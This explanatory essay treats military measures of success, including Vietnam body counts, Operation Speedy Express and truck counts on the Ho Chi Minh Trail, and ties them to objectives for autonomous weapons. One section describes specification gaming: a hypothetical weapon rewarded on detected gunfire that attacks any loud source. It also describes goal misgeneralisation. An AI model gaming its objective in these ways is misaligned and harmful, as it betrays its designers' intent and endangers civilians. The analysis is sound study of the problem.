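# Military measures of success and the objectives of autonomous weapons

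## Commander's intent, measures of success and machine objectives

Armed forces judge their operations partly by counting enemy soldiers killed, vehicles destroyed, villages under government control and drone strikes confirmed on video. Each count is a proxy for something the commander wants that is usually harder to observe, such as an enemy who gives up or a population that is safe. Commanders and governments use these numbers to decide which units to praise, where to send supplies and whether a war is going well. Soldiers have also changed how they fight to suit the numbers, from Vietnam in the 1960s to Ukraine in 2026, sometimes at the expense of what the commander wanted.

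Engineers face a related problem when they build autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Someone must define success for such a weapon in advance, in a form a computer can evaluate. Military doctrine, economics and machine learning each have their own terms for the gap between a stated objective and the intended one.

### What commander's intent is for

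When commanders assign a task in an order, they also issue an intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state, meant to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits. *AJP-3*, NATO's main doctrine for the conduct of operations, revised in 2025, sets out the idea. An intent has no fixed format, but it usually gives a purpose (why the force is acting) and one or more objectives (the conditions that define success). It also contains limits, because it should respect the applicable law and deal clearly with the protection of civilians.

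Suppose a brigade commander orders a company to seize a bridge by dawn so that the brigade's vehicles can cross the river, but the company finds the bridge in ruins. A company commander who knows the purpose as well as the task can look for a ford upstream, secure it and tell the brigade to change its route, instead of just reporting the damage and waiting. Knowing the purpose also helps when things go better than expected. If the far bank is empty, the company can push on without asking.

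Commander's intent is part of a wider philosophy that NATO calls mission command, in which senior commanders set the aim and the people closest to the problem decide how to reach it. Subordinates are told what outcome they are contributing to, what effect they should create and why. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff likewise want leaders to write orders that focus on the purpose of an operation and leave out the details of how to perform each task. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent Defined* treats intent as permission for a subordinate to depart from the plan of attack if necessary to achieve what the commander ultimately wants.

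Officers find these statements hard to write. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent* lists common faults, including running to several pages and dwelling on the "how" or the "what". It favours a format of purpose, method and end state.

An intent can be short only because its readers already know so much. In NATO's account, mission command depends on mutual trust, a common culture within the force and experience shared by commanders and subordinates. The company commander at the ruined bridge knows, without reading it in the intent, that the brigade wants its vehicles to arrive intact, that shelling the nearby village would be a poor way to secure the ford, and that a crossing two days late is worth very little. Anyone writing the same objective for a machine has to include this knowledge or supply it some other way.

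### Doing the task and getting the result

A staff also needs a way to tell whether the force is getting closer to the end state. US doctrine separates two kinds of indicator. A measure of performance, such as the number of sorties flown, gauges how well a unit carried out an action. A measure of effectiveness tracks change in the situation by comparing several observations over time. ALSSA's *Operation Assessment* (2026), a manual that the US Army, Marine Corps, Navy, Air Force and Space Force share, matches measures of performance to the question "Are we doing things right?" and measures of effectiveness to "Are we doing the right things?"

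In the manual's example, the objective is air superiority around a capital city. The required effect is to reduce the enemy air force to less than 30 per cent of its strength in the area. One task that should help is a series of attacks on enemy airfields. The number of attack sorties is a measure of performance. The measures of effectiveness include changes in the number of enemy combat patrols near the city and in the number of contacts with the enemy, measured against a baseline the staff records beforehand.

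A unit can fly every planned sortie and still achieve nothing, for any of three reasons that ALSSA gives. The task may have been wrong, the unit may have done the right task badly, or the enemy may have found a counter. Only the second has much chance of showing up in a measure of performance, and a count of sorties would not show it.

The manual also rates measures of performance as typically simple to choose and measures of effectiveness as typically challenging. Sortie counts come from the force's own logs, while counts of enemy patrols depend on intelligence about people who are trying to hide. A staff that is short of time will be tempted to brief the sortie counts because it already has them.

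A measure of effectiveness is also different from the effect itself. Contacts with the enemy may fall because the enemy is beaten, because he has moved to the next province, or because friendly patrols have stopped leaving their base. ALSSA therefore advises analysts to word indicators neutrally (as a "change in" something), to test several explanations for any change and to look for evidence against the one they favour. It adds that the needs of assessment should not drive operations. In *AJP-3*, NATO similarly states that assessment takes military judgement, cannot become mechanistic and should keep performance and effectiveness separate. This advice is sensible protection against honest error, but it protects less against people who have a stake in the number.

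### Anti-aircraft guns on merchant ships

The phrase "measure of effectiveness" is older than current doctrine. Scientists used it in the Second World War when doing operations research, which applied quantitative methods to military problems. One of their examples, still among the clearest, comes from *Methods of operations research* (Morse and Kimball, 1951), a textbook that first appeared in classified form just after the war.

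Early in the Second World War, air attacks seriously damaged many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean. The British put anti-aircraft guns and crews on some of the ships. This was expensive, other units wanted the guns, and the crews had little training. For nearly a year people argued over whether to continue. The gunners shot down the attacking aircraft in only about 4 per cent of attacks, which strongly supported the sceptics. The main argument for the guns seemed to be that they made the sailors feel safer.

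The analysts then considered the guns' purpose, which was to help merchant ships reach port. Destroying aircraft was only one way of doing that. They compared ships whose crews had fired with ships that had no gun or had not used it. In low-level attacks, about 10 per cent of the ships that fired sank, against about 25 per cent of those that did not. Morse and Kimball reckoned that the guns more than paid for themselves if they more than halved the chance of sinking, and here they cut it by a factor of about 2.5. The guns plausibly worked by spoiling the bombers' aim, since bombing was considerably less accurate when they were firing. The comparison gave the same result for dive-bombing attacks, and this evidence ended the argument over the guns.

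The comparison has a weakness because nobody assigned ships at random to fire or hold fire. Some crews may have failed to fire because the attack surprised them, and a ship caught by surprise is more likely to sink whatever its gunners do. This could explain part of the gap between 10 and 25 per cent. However, the drop in bombing accuracy suggests that the guns did help, and they could be worth having even if they accounted for only part of the gap.

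The count of aircraft shot down was accurate, and no one had cheated or tried to hit a target number. It still nearly led to a bad decision because it didn't measure whether the guns protected the ships. The outcome could have been much worse if the gunners had earned a bonus for each aircraft. They would have had a reason to wait for a close, certain shot, even though the best way to save the ship is to open fire early and spoil the pilot's aim before the bombs fall.

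### Where a machine's objective comes from

People set a machine's objective during training, at acceptance and before a mission, and different people usually do so at each stage.

Engineers write a reward function to score a learning system's behaviour during training. Reward functions are usually used in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, often in a simulator. The function returns a number when the system acts, and the training algorithm adjusts the system's internal settings to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Over many repetitions, the system moves towards behaviour that maximises the expected total r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, where each r is the reward at one step of an exercise lasting T steps. Anything the engineers left out of the reward function does not affect the score, however obvious it would be to a soldier. For systems that learn from labelled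 examples, such as a classifier that picks out tanks in images, a loss function plays the same role by penalising each wrong label.

The reward function is normally used only during training. It shapes how the weapon behaves in the field, and a commander cannot change that behaviour by issuing an order. A well-chosen reward also does not guarantee the right behaviour in new conditions. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes goal misgeneralisation, where a system that did well in training pursues a different objective once its surroundings change.

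Before an armed force accepts or fields a finished system, testers check that it meets a standard called the evaluation criterion. The criterion might require the system to hit nine out of ten target vehicles on a test range and none of the decoys. Developers do not train the system directly on this criterion, but it shapes the system because they discard versions that fail and rework the design until one passes.

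A reasonable criterion can mislead for the same reason that the count of aircraft did. Morse and Kimball describe nets that merchant ships hung from booms to catch torpedoes. The nets stopped about 85 per cent of the Germans' electric torpedoes and 20 per cent of the air-propelled ones. German submarines carried the two types in a ratio of about 60 to 40, so the nets stopped 59 per cent overall, and since they covered only about three quarters of a ship's length, the protection came to 44 per cent. Nets with those figures would pass many acceptance tests. At sea, U-boats torpedoed 25 ships that had nets, at least 12 of which were not using them at the time. The nets saved the equivalent of between three and four ships and cargoes, but fitting them to 590 vessels cost about twice what those ships were worth. The analysts recommended that no more ships carry them.

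Before a mission, commanders and operators set limits on the geographical area, the time window, the classes of target and the number of shots. Some of these are hard constraints, which, unlike penalties, no amount of reward can outweigh. Suppose a reward function gives 10 points for each enemy vehicle destroyed and subtracts 50 for damage to a protected building. A plan that destroys six vehicles and one such building scores 10, and so beats a plan that does nothing. If the penalty were 500, a plan that destroyed 51 vehicles and the building would still score 10. A hard constraint against damaging protected buildings would rule out both plans whatever they scored. But it works only if the weapon can recognise the forbidden case. Software can check a position against a map boundary fairly reliably, whereas its check for "no civilians nearby" is only as good as its sensors and classifier.

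A system without machine learning has an evaluation criterion and mission limits but no reward function. Its programmers write the behaviour directly, as in a defensive gun that fires at any object approaching above a set speed within a set arc. They can still choose a bad rule, and testers can still choose a bad test. What is missing is an automatic search through possible behaviours for whatever scores best. (Engineers who tune the speed threshold against test results bring back a mild form of that search.)

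None of the three does what commander's intent does. An intent matters most when the plan has failed, because subordinates can use the stated purpose to work out what to do instead. In a situation its designers did not foresee, a weapon continues with whatever its training or programming produces. Large language models narrow the difference somewhat, since they can take a written purpose as input and act on it. How faithfully they do so depends on how their developers trained and tested them.

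### Goodhart's law and specification gaming

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known general form, that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target. The best-known military example is the body count in Vietnam, a tally of enemy dead. Daddis recounts in *No Sure Victory* (2009) that the US commander there put attrition before pacification.

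Goodhart's law is an observation about how people and institutions behave. It does not specify how quickly a measure becomes unreliable, and some measures hold up much better than others. A measure holds up better when there are few easy ways to raise the number without improving what it stands for. For example, the number of ships that reached port is harder to inflate than the number of aircraft that gunners report shooting down, which can rise through optimistic reporting, among other things.

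In machine learning the corresponding failure is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its author did not want. In an example invented by Colijn and Podar, engineers want a weapon to reduce enemy presence in a conflict zone and use the amount of detected gunfire as a proxy. The weapon begins to attack any source of loud noise, including construction sites and fireworks. The scenario is crude, and a competent tester would probably catch the fault, but it shows accurately how a proxy can fail. Gunfire noise is a fair guide to enemy presence as long as nobody acts on the noise itself, but it stops being one when a system can raise its score by silencing anything loud. Colijn and Podar call this reward hacking and reserve "specification gaming" for exploiting loopholes in rules and constraints, though many researchers use "specification gaming" for both.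 Experiments with learning agents have produced real cases, with much lower stakes.

Goodhart's law and specification gaming describe similar outcomes with different causes. A soldier who inflates a figure knows what the commander meant but has a reason to do something else. A training algorithm can produce a similar result without any motive, because it raises the score in whatever way it finds. The designer's intention affects how it does this only if that intention is reflected in the scoring, the training data or the constraints.

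### The multitask model

Goodhart's law describes the problem but not what to do about it. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom offered guidance in a 1991 paper on what they called multitask principal–agent analysis. In their model, an agent does work for a principal. The work has several parts, and the agent divides effort among them, but the principal can measure only some of the parts. The principal pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured output. Economists call the incentives high-powered when the bonus is large relative to the wage.

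Suppose a squad has ten hours to divide between patrolling and talking to villagers, which it finds equally tiring. An hour of patrolling is worth 1 to the commander and appears in a log. An hour of talking to villagers is worth 3, because it yields warnings and goodwill, but nobody can measure it. On a fixed wage, the squad has no reason to resist when the commander asks it to spend all ten hours with the villagers, and the total value is 10 × 3 = 30. If the commander then adds a bonus for each hour of patrol, the squad patrols for all ten hours. The log shows more patrolling, but the total value falls by two thirds, to 10 × 1 = 10.

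In this simple version, the size of the bonus makes no difference because any bonus shifts all ten hours to patrol. Effort usually shifts less abruptly, and Holmström and Milgrom's general model allows for this. The best bonus then depends on how much unmeasured work the agent drops for each extra hour of measured work. If an extra hour on patrol displaces a fifth of an hour with the villagers, its net value is 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4, so the commander should set the bonus at no more than 0.4 an hour. Without the villagers to consider, the limit would be 1. If the extra hour displaces a third of an hour, its net value is zero, and so is the best bonus. If it displaces more than a third, any bonus does harm.

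For one measured and one unmeasured task, the best bonus rate b is

b = (V₁ − kV₂) / (1 + rσ²c)

where V₁ and V₂ are the values of an extra hour of measured and unmeasured work, r is the agent's dislike of risk, σ² is the amount of random noise in the measure, and c describes how steeply the agent's cost rises with more measured work. The top line is the calculation in the squad example. The bottom line adds an older result: when luck affects the measured output, a large bonus makes the agent's pay a gamble, so a noisier measure calls for a smaller bonus.

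The practical advice is to weaken rewards for measured work when it competes with important work that cannot be measured. A common instinct is instead to reward whatever can be counted and hope that the rest gets done. Holmström and Milgrom also discuss giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, so that a strong bonus for one does not draw effort from the other, and restricting what the agent is allowed to do. Restrictions are cruder than bonuses but work without a good measure of output.

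This argument assumes that the agent will do a fair amount of useful work for the fixed wage alone. That is plausible for soldiers, who have orders, training and comrades, and who mostly care whether they win. If the squad would do no work without a bonus, removing the bonus does not help, and the commander may reasonably prefer ten hours of patrolling to none.

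## The body count in Vietnam

The United States sent ground combat units to South Vietnam in 1965 to save its government from the Viet Cong, the South's communist insurgents, and from the North Vietnamese army fighting beside them. The war had no front line, so commanders could not measure progress by the territory they took. They counted many other things instead, and the body count mattered most to many of the officers doing the fighting.

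### From Honolulu to the crossover point

In February 1966 President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers met General William Westmoreland in Honolulu. Westmoreland led Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), the US headquarters in Saigon. *Planning for a War in Paradise* (Daddis, 2019) lists the six goals he took back to Saigon for the year. MACV was to raise the share of South Vietnamese living in secure areas from 50 to 60 per cent, open half of the critical roads and railways, up from a fifth, and destroy about half of the enemy's base areas. It was also to defend the bases, towns and farmland the government already held, and to extend pacification, the programme for bringing government control and services to the countryside, to another 235,000 people in priority areas. The last goal was to inflict losses on enemy forces at least as fast as they could put new men in the field.

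The point at which losses overtake replacements was called the crossover point. Beyond it the enemy's army shrinks, and if it shrinks far enough its leaders may give up. The historian Edwin Moïse writes in *The War in Numbers* that this idea appealed to the US military because it never had permission to invade Laos or North Vietnam on a large scale, so it placed much of its hope in wearing down the forces in the South. Attrition was last on the list, but Westmoreland put it first because he thought pacification had to wait until his troops had broken the enemy's large units. His chief intelligence officer, whom Daddis quotes in *No Sure Victory*, saw no way to get an attrition rate without counting bodies.

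The calculation is simple. In any year,

change in enemy strength = recruits + infiltrators from the North − losses

and the enemy is past the crossover point when the result is negative. MACV based its estimate of losses mainly on the body count. For every 100 known dead it assumed that another 28 (by 1967, another 35) would die of their wounds after evacuation or never fight again. Prisoners and defectors came on top.

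*A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975) collects the papers in which Pentagon analysts checked these figures during the war. The official losses for 1967 were 88,100 bodies, 30,900 men dead or disabled from wounds, 17,700 defectors and 6,000 prisoners, or about 142,700 in all. MACV's estimates of recruits and infiltrators came to about 122,000, a partly notional figure because the analysts had doubled the infiltration for the first half of the year. On these figures, enemy losses had passed the crossover point, exceeding replacements by about 20,000 men. But each body counted added 1.35 men to the losses, so an overcount of about 15,000 bodies, or 17 per cent, would have eliminated the margin.

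The other Honolulu goals were harder to measure than the body count, which gave every battalion a number after every fight. Nobody had settled what "secure" meant, for example. US officials said that half the population lived in secure areas, while a newspaper reported in the same week that less than a sixth of the country was sufficiently free of Viet Cong influence.

### How units produced the count

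The enemy dead were hard to count accurately. In a November 1967 paper, the Pentagon analysts noted that the enemy took great trouble to carry off his dead. Jungle and swamp hid other bodies, sniper fire kept searchers away, and nobody could count the dead in many areas that artillery and bombers had hit. These problems tended to make the count too low, but the temptation to exaggerate when an honest figure would make a battle look like a failure tended to make it too high.

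Officers' careers made that temptation strong. According to Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, Army officers generally held a field command for only six or twelve months, and their superiors then wrote the evaluations on which promotion depended. Winning a district over to the government takes much longer. The body count was the one number a commander could reliably raise during his tour, by pursuing the enemy more aggressively and leaving pacification to someone else. Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts this shift of effort, with promotion in place of the bonus. The threat of dismissal also pushed commanders to raise the body count. The obituary *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013) includes a story in which a colonel tells a general that the Viet Cong are getting harder to find. The general replies that brigade commanders are not,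 implying that the colonel could be replaced.

Some officers invented the figures. H. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later led US forces in the 1991 Gulf War, recalled callers asking over the radio for his body count after a battle. When he said he didn't know, they told him to make one up, and he would eventually give them a number such as 250. Other units counted the same bodies twice or reported possible kills as certain ones. In the Army's 1970 *Study on Military Professionalism*, quoted in Wikipedia's *Vietnam War body count controversy*, junior officers said that superiors gave them quotas and sent them out to recount until they had enough.

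Inventing bodies only distorted the statistics, but other ways of raising the count killed people. Units went on unnecessary missions, and some of their own men died. Soldiers also counted dead civilians as enemy, including some killed in crossfire and others they had shot without good reason to think they were fighters. Stricter checking would have caught invented counts such as Schwarzkopf's 250. It would have done much less to catch civilians counted as enemy, because a dead farmer looks much like a dead guerrilla without a rifle. Requiring a body for every claim could even have made matters worse, by pushing units from inventing bodies to methods that killed people.

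Pressure over body counts varied between divisions. HistoryNet quotes General Frederick Weyand, who commanded the 25th Infantry Division, as saying that he did not know his division's body count and did not much care. He thought measuring progress by the number of dead was ridiculous.

### Operation Speedy Express

The 9th Infantry Division was at the other extreme. Under Major General Julian Ewell, it fought in the Mekong Delta, a rice-growing region of nearly six million people. State Department officials had worried from the start about what large numbers of US troops would do to civilians there. The division carried out Operation Speedy Express from December 1968 to the end of May 1969. The journalist Nick Turse, writing for Type Investigations in 2008, gives the reported results as 10,899 enemy dead, 267 American dead and 748 captured weapons. Vietnam War Commemoration's *Operation SPEEDY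 EXPRESS Begins* gives the same figures in rounded form. The division therefore reported about 41 enemy dead for each American killed, and one captured weapon for about every 15 enemy dead.

The kill ratio rose steeply as the operation went on. A history of the operation, excerpted on Bookmate, puts the ratio at 24 to 1 in the first month, 68 to 1 in March and 134 to 1 in April. Turse's earlier article gives 76 to 1 for March and about 10 to 1 as the usual American ratio. A rising ratio does not by itself show whether the dead were combatants or civilians. The division was making heavy use of snipers and of helicopters at night, which can kill armed or unarmed people at little risk to Americans.

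The missing weapons are better evidence. Army officials explained the gap by saying that the ground was swampy, much of the fighting took place at night, and aircraft did much of the killing. MACV added in 1971 that many of the dead were guerrillas who carried no weapon. Each explanation has some merit. A helicopter crew cannot land in the dark to pick up a rifle from a canal, but it also cannot check whom it has shot, so this explanation is also a reason to doubt the count. A sergeant who served in the operation wrote to Westmoreland that many canals and paddies were dry for part of the year, and that soldiers made up stories about weapons lost in the water. When *Newsweek* reporters investigated in 1971, all their sources said that the enemy had plenty of arms. Major Edwin Deagle, an officer in the division, found that one of its ten battalions had captured 40 per cent of the weapons the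 division took. Terrain alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference between units of the same division.

The sergeant's anonymous letters, sent in 1970 and 1971, describe how the count grew. Helicopters hovered over men in the fields until the men got scared and ran, and the gunners then shot them for running. Snipers shot farmers from long range. Artillery observers refused to fire on villages that their maps marked as populated, so the battalion commander would falsely report that the company was in contact with the enemy, which allowed the guns to fire. The restriction on firing near civilians was meant to apply regardless of the body count, but the exception to it depended on a report from the officer who was under pressure to raise that count.

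Other witnesses support much of this. Major William Taylor was flying with Colonel Ira Hunt, Ewell's deputy, when the door gunner opened fire on people in a rice paddy. Hunt told him the people were Viet Cong because they wore black pyjamas. Taylor said he had thought field workers wore those. David Hackworth, who commanded the sergeant's battalion, later blamed the deaths of many civilians on the drive for a high body count. Hunt denied this and told Turse he found it unbelievable that soldiers would shoot innocent people to raise the count.

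The Army's acting general counsel asked a respected Vietnam veteran to assess the first letter, and this anonymous reviewer found it credible. He noted that an officer's career could depend on his service in Vietnam, and that if units also earned rest periods, leave and decorations by their body counts, the pressure to kill indiscriminately, or at least to report every dead Vietnamese as an enemy, would be "practically irresistible". Economists would call these high-powered incentives. The sergeant said that nobody needed to order the killing of civilians, and that he knew of no one who had.

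In 1972 the Army's inspector general wrote that there was no means of establishing the exact number of civilian casualties, but that a "fairly solid case" existed for between 5,000 and 7,000, according to a passage quoted in HeraldNet's *Controversial Vietnam general urged body counts* (2009). If all of these people died and were included in the body count, civilians made up between 46 and 64 per cent of it. That is an upper range, because "casualties" can include the wounded and some dead civilians may never have entered the count. Even half that share would mean that between 23 and 32 per cent of the reported enemy dead were civilians.

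In April 1969, before Speedy Express ended, Ewell was promoted to command II Field Force, the largest US combat command in Vietnam. Askonas attributes the promotion to General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's successor. Pacification officials were furious about the operation, which in Askonas's account undid years of their work, but their complaint carried less weight than the kill ratio. Army leaders stopped an inquiry into the sergeant's letters in September 1971, soon after it began. Turse found no record that anyone in the division was court-martialed for killing civilians during the operation.

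### Kinnard's survey

Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general who had become a professor of political science, asked other generals in 1974 what they thought of the war. As Frank Jones of the US Army War College describes it, he sent 60 questions to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972 and promised them anonymity. About 64 per cent replied, or roughly 110 men. Of these, 61 per cent said that body counts were "often inflated", and 55 per cent called the kill ratio a misleading way to estimate progress. (Kinnard later told a newspaper that 61 per cent had thought the count "grossly exaggerated", which is stronger than the wording in the survey results.)

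A third of the generals did not answer, and they may have been less critical of the count. Even if all of them thought it was fair, the critics would still make up 39 per cent of everyone Kinnard asked. By 1974 the war was going badly, and bad statistics were convenient to blame. But the respondents had commanded the units that produced the counts, so many were criticising their own reports or those of their subordinates. History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* includes one respondent's comment that many commanders had sent in false reports to avoid losing their jobs. Another respondent shuddered to think how many American soldiers had died on missions to count bodies.

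The survey is good evidence that false reporting was widespread, but much weaker evidence of the size of the error, since a general can know that counts were often inflated without knowing by how much.

### How wrong the total was

Askonas argues that the count at MACV level was off by no more than 15 or 20 per cent, even if many of the reports behind it were false, judging by what historians now know of North Vietnamese losses. He says that small infantry patrols were the most prone to inflate their figures, but that the largest share of the count came from artillery and bombing, where assessors were more careful.

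Moïse reaches a similar view for different reasons. He accepts that units exaggerated wildly, but thinks the uncounted enemy dead at least roughly balanced the false claims. Bombs and shells killed many in places that nobody inspected, and others died of disease. The United States claimed to have killed 851,000 communist soldiers between 1965 and 1972. Vietnam's government has since put the communist side's losses at 1.1 million dead and 300,000 missing. These totals are compatible, but they cannot confirm a margin of 15 or 20 per cent, because the Vietnamese figures are rounded to the nearest hundred thousand, cover the whole war, and may include deaths from illness.

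Estimates from the time cast more doubt on the count. The Pentagon analysts used captured enemy documents, such as mess accounts, strength returns and medical reports, to calculate what share of each unit died per month, then applied those rates to the enemy's estimated strength. In January 1968 they estimated 127,000 killed in action from 1965 to 1967, compared with an official count of 179,000. In October 1968, with more documents, they estimated 138,000 up to the middle of that year, about half the official number.

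The method had serious weaknesses, which the analysts mostly admitted. The rate for guerrillas rested on 7 documents in the first study and 12 in the second. The first study also left out documents that mentioned no deaths, which raised its estimate. The strength figures may be a bigger problem, because applying a death rate to too small an army gives too few deaths. Moïse shows that MACV's leaders wanted those figures low. In 1967 Westmoreland blocked a large upward revision, and MACV later dropped the part-time militias from the total. MACV listed 55,744 men in North Vietnamese units in the South on the eve of the Tet Offensive, the communists' nationwide attack at the end of January 1968. By July its analysts put the January figure at 93,501. The later Pentagon study used revised strengths, which removes some of this error but probably not all.

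The count could therefore have been anywhere from somewhat below the true number of soldiers killed in action to about twice that number. Askonas's figure is plausible, but he states it with more confidence than the evidence supports. Even an error of 17 per cent would have been enough to change the conclusion about whether the enemy had passed the crossover point in 1967.

If Moïse is correct, false claims and uncounted dead happened to be about equal across the whole country over several years. There is no reason to expect that they balanced in a particular province or month. A headquarters could perhaps have used the total to judge the enemy's losses in the war as a whole, but not to decide which of two brigades was doing better, and that comparison shaped officers' careers.

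### Many indicators and no ranking

Daddis argues that the Army in Vietnam measured much more than the body count, contrary to the popular story. MACV's monthly "Measurement of Progress" reports included data on force ratios, air sorties, lost weapons, road security and hamlet defence. Askonas puts the number of metrics at more than 180, including the Hamlet Evaluation System, which graded villages by how far the government controlled them. The problem, in Daddis's account, was that few people analysed this material and the headquarters had never agreed on where the main threat lay. Without a clear strategy, it could not tell field commanders which numbers mattered. A body count was of some use in a battle against North Vietnamese regiments in the highlands, but very little use in judging whether a village in the delta was freeing itself from the Viet Cong.

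Some readers think this lets Westmoreland off too lightly. *The On-Going Battle for the Soul of the Army*, in Small Wars Journal, traces the body count and the harm that went with it to the crossover point. The two accounts can be reconciled. If a headquarters collects 180 indicators and does not rank them, officers lower down will rank them by what their superiors reward. Westmoreland could therefore read reports on many indicators while Taylor, in the 9th Division, concluded that "body count was everything". Daddis himself says the attrition goal came to overshadow everything else agreed in Honolulu.

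Askonas thinks the worst mistake at headquarters was to greatly underestimate how many losses the enemy was willing to bear, and how far he could control them by choosing when to fight. In Operation Attleboro, in the autumn of 1966, for example, US units reported inflicting 1,016 casualties on a Viet Cong division northwest of Saigon, and the general in charge was very pleased. After the first week of November, the division refused battle and moved closer to its bases in Cambodia. It came back when the Americans left, and its political hold on the villages had survived. The Pentagon analysts saw signs of the same pattern across the country. Between the last quarter of 1965 and the last quarter of 1966, armed helicopter sorties roughly doubled and US and allied ground operations increased sharply, but the enemy's rate of loss hardly changed.

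If the enemy can reduce his losses whenever they become too high, he may never reach the crossover point, however hard the Americans press. Even an accurate body count would not have revealed this, though a loss rate that stayed flat as American effort rose was a strong hint. At headquarters, the larger fault was a theory of victory that assumed the United States could control the enemy's losses. In the field, the count did great damage because officers' careers depended on it, and better calculations in Saigon would not have helped. The usual lesson, that the Army relied on a false number, is therefore only partly right.

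### What the Army changed

The Army did little to reform the body count during the war. Abrams considered the security of the population a better test, but Daddis notes that Abrams never revised MACV's metrics. After moving to a higher post, Ewell stated in an order that he would not tolerate the killing of civilians. The indicators lost some of their importance in 1972 because the fighting had become more conventional and the Americans could again judge it by movements of the front.

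The Army also had not decided that Ewell's methods were wrong. After Ewell retired in 1973, the chief of staff invited him to write them up with Hunt for use in future operations, and the Army published their book in 1974 in its series of Vietnam studies. In it they denied being obsessed with the body count and claimed their approach had made the war less brutal.

Later commanders were more wary of body counts, at least in public. In 2002 General Tommy Franks, who led the US campaign in Afghanistan, told reporters that "we don't do body counts". US headquarters in Afghanistan and Iraq still released figures for enemy dead from time to time.

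## Counting trucks from sensors on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

From 1968 to 1972, the US Air Force bombed the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos, the network of roads, paths and rivers that carried North Vietnamese supplies to the South. It judged the results mainly from aircraft and electronic sensors because it had almost nobody on the ground to check them, whereas soldiers in South Vietnam could sometimes search for bodies after a fight.

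*The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), an official Air Force history, traces the programme to 1966, when Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had lost faith in bombing North Vietnam. A group of scientists, the Jason Summer Study, recommended an electronic barrier across the supply routes instead. They estimated the cost at perhaps $800 million, not counting aircraft, and warned that the enemy would try to trick the sensors and find new routes. The project had several cover names. According to Air Force Magazine (2004), Igloo White at first meant only the technology used in Laos but became the name people remembered for the whole programme.

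The Air Force tested the system in late 1967 and began the first bombing campaign based on it, Commando Hunt, in November 1968. It ran seven of these campaigns, using odd numbers for those in the dry seasons, when trucks moved freely, and even numbers for those in the rainy seasons. The campaigns ended when North Vietnam invaded the South in March 1972.

### From a sensor to an air strike

Aircraft dropped strings of sensors along known roads. Acoustic sensors, adapted from devices for hunting submarines, hung in the undergrowth, while seismic sensors stuck in the ground and picked up vibrations. A relay aircraft passed their signals to a computer centre at Nakhon Phanom, an air base in Thailand, where a unit called Task Force Alpha worked out how many trucks were moving, in which direction and how fast.

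Commando Bolt was the most automated form of attack. In the dry season of 1969–70, each Commando Bolt site had up to four strings of three to six sensors, with about 660 feet between sensors. If a convoy set off one sensor and then the next 30 seconds later, it was moving at about 15 miles an hour and should reach an aiming point two miles ahead in eight minutes. An intelligence officer read the predicted arrival time from a computer console, and a controller radioed it to a waiting aircraft. The crew of an F-4 fighter-bomber entered it into a small onboard computer, which gave them the course, height and speed they needed to bomb the point as the trucks arrived.

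The F-4 crews found the point by radio navigation and did not have to see the trucks. If the convoy in the example slowed to 12 miles an hour after the last sensor, it would be 0.4 miles short of the point when the bombs fell. People still ordered every strike, as they generally do with AI systems that recommend targets, but they often relied on predictions about vehicles nobody had seen.

Most of the claimed kills came from other methods. The most productive aircraft was the AC-130, a transport fitted with guns and its own night sensors. Task Force Alpha told AC-130 crews where traffic was heavy, and the crews found the trucks themselves. In 1969–70 AC-130s claimed 3,384 trucks destroyed or damaged, about a third of the total, while Commando Bolt teams claimed about a tenth. General Alton Slay later ran operations for the Seventh Air Force, the headquarters in charge of the campaign. He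 did not think anyone could prove that Commando Bolt had killed a single truck.

### Why the Air Force counted trucks

Commando Hunt aimed to reduce the flow of enemy resources into South Vietnam. The Air Force could not directly observe the tonnage that arrived, which was the obvious measure of success, but it could count burning trucks.

The original plan gave first priority to blocking roads with bomb craters surrounded by mines, second to attacking depots and similar sites, and third to attacking convoys. A blocked road might delay a hundred trucks all night without adding to the number destroyed. General David Jones, who had been the Seventh Air Force's vice commander, said that the campaign could have been completely successful without killing any trucks. Its commander, General George Brown, also warned against relying on truck kills. Yet Nalty describes the usual measures of success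 as truck kills and secondary explosions, which are the further blasts that bombs set off among stored supplies.

For a time, American intelligence tried to keep a running total of North Vietnam's trucks, adding imports and subtracting losses. It gave up after realising that the Soviet Union and eastern Europe could build an estimated 50,000 trucks a month and easily replace whatever the bombing destroyed. In 1969 Air Force analysts tended to compare trucks killed with trucks sighted. A high ratio showed that crews were good at hitting the trucks they found, but not whether North Vietnam was running short of transport. Commanders had no threshold to reach in the war on trucks comparable to the crossover point in the ground war, and the goal became to destroy as many trucks as possible.

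### Scoring a kill

The claims grew quickly over the first three dry seasons:

| Campaign | Trucks claimed destroyed or damaged | Share of cargo said to reach the South |
|---|---|---|
| Commando Hunt I, 1968–69 | 6,009 | 18% |
| Commando Hunt III, 1969–70 | 10,032 | 29% |
| Commando Hunt V, 1970–71 | 20,926 | 12% |

The Air Force claimed about 46,000 trucks for all four dry-season campaigns, which leaves roughly 10,000 for Commando Hunt VII.

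Colonel William Fairbrother, who commanded a special operations wing, insisted that his crews' claims were sound because a truck that did not "blow or burn" did not count as a kill. This rule excluded trucks that had merely stopped, but crews had to apply it at night, often through haze and smoke. The North Vietnamese also sometimes put cans of fuel in wrecked trucks. When gunfire ignited the fuel, the wreck looked like a new kill, and the flames overwhelmed the infrared sensors that might have exposed the trick.

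"Damaged" was a looser category. The bomblets that Air Force crews dropped in Commando Bolt attacks threw fragments too light to do much harm except to radiators, tyres and fuel tanks. A driver with spare parts could presumably repair some of those trucks, and another crew could then claim the same truck again.

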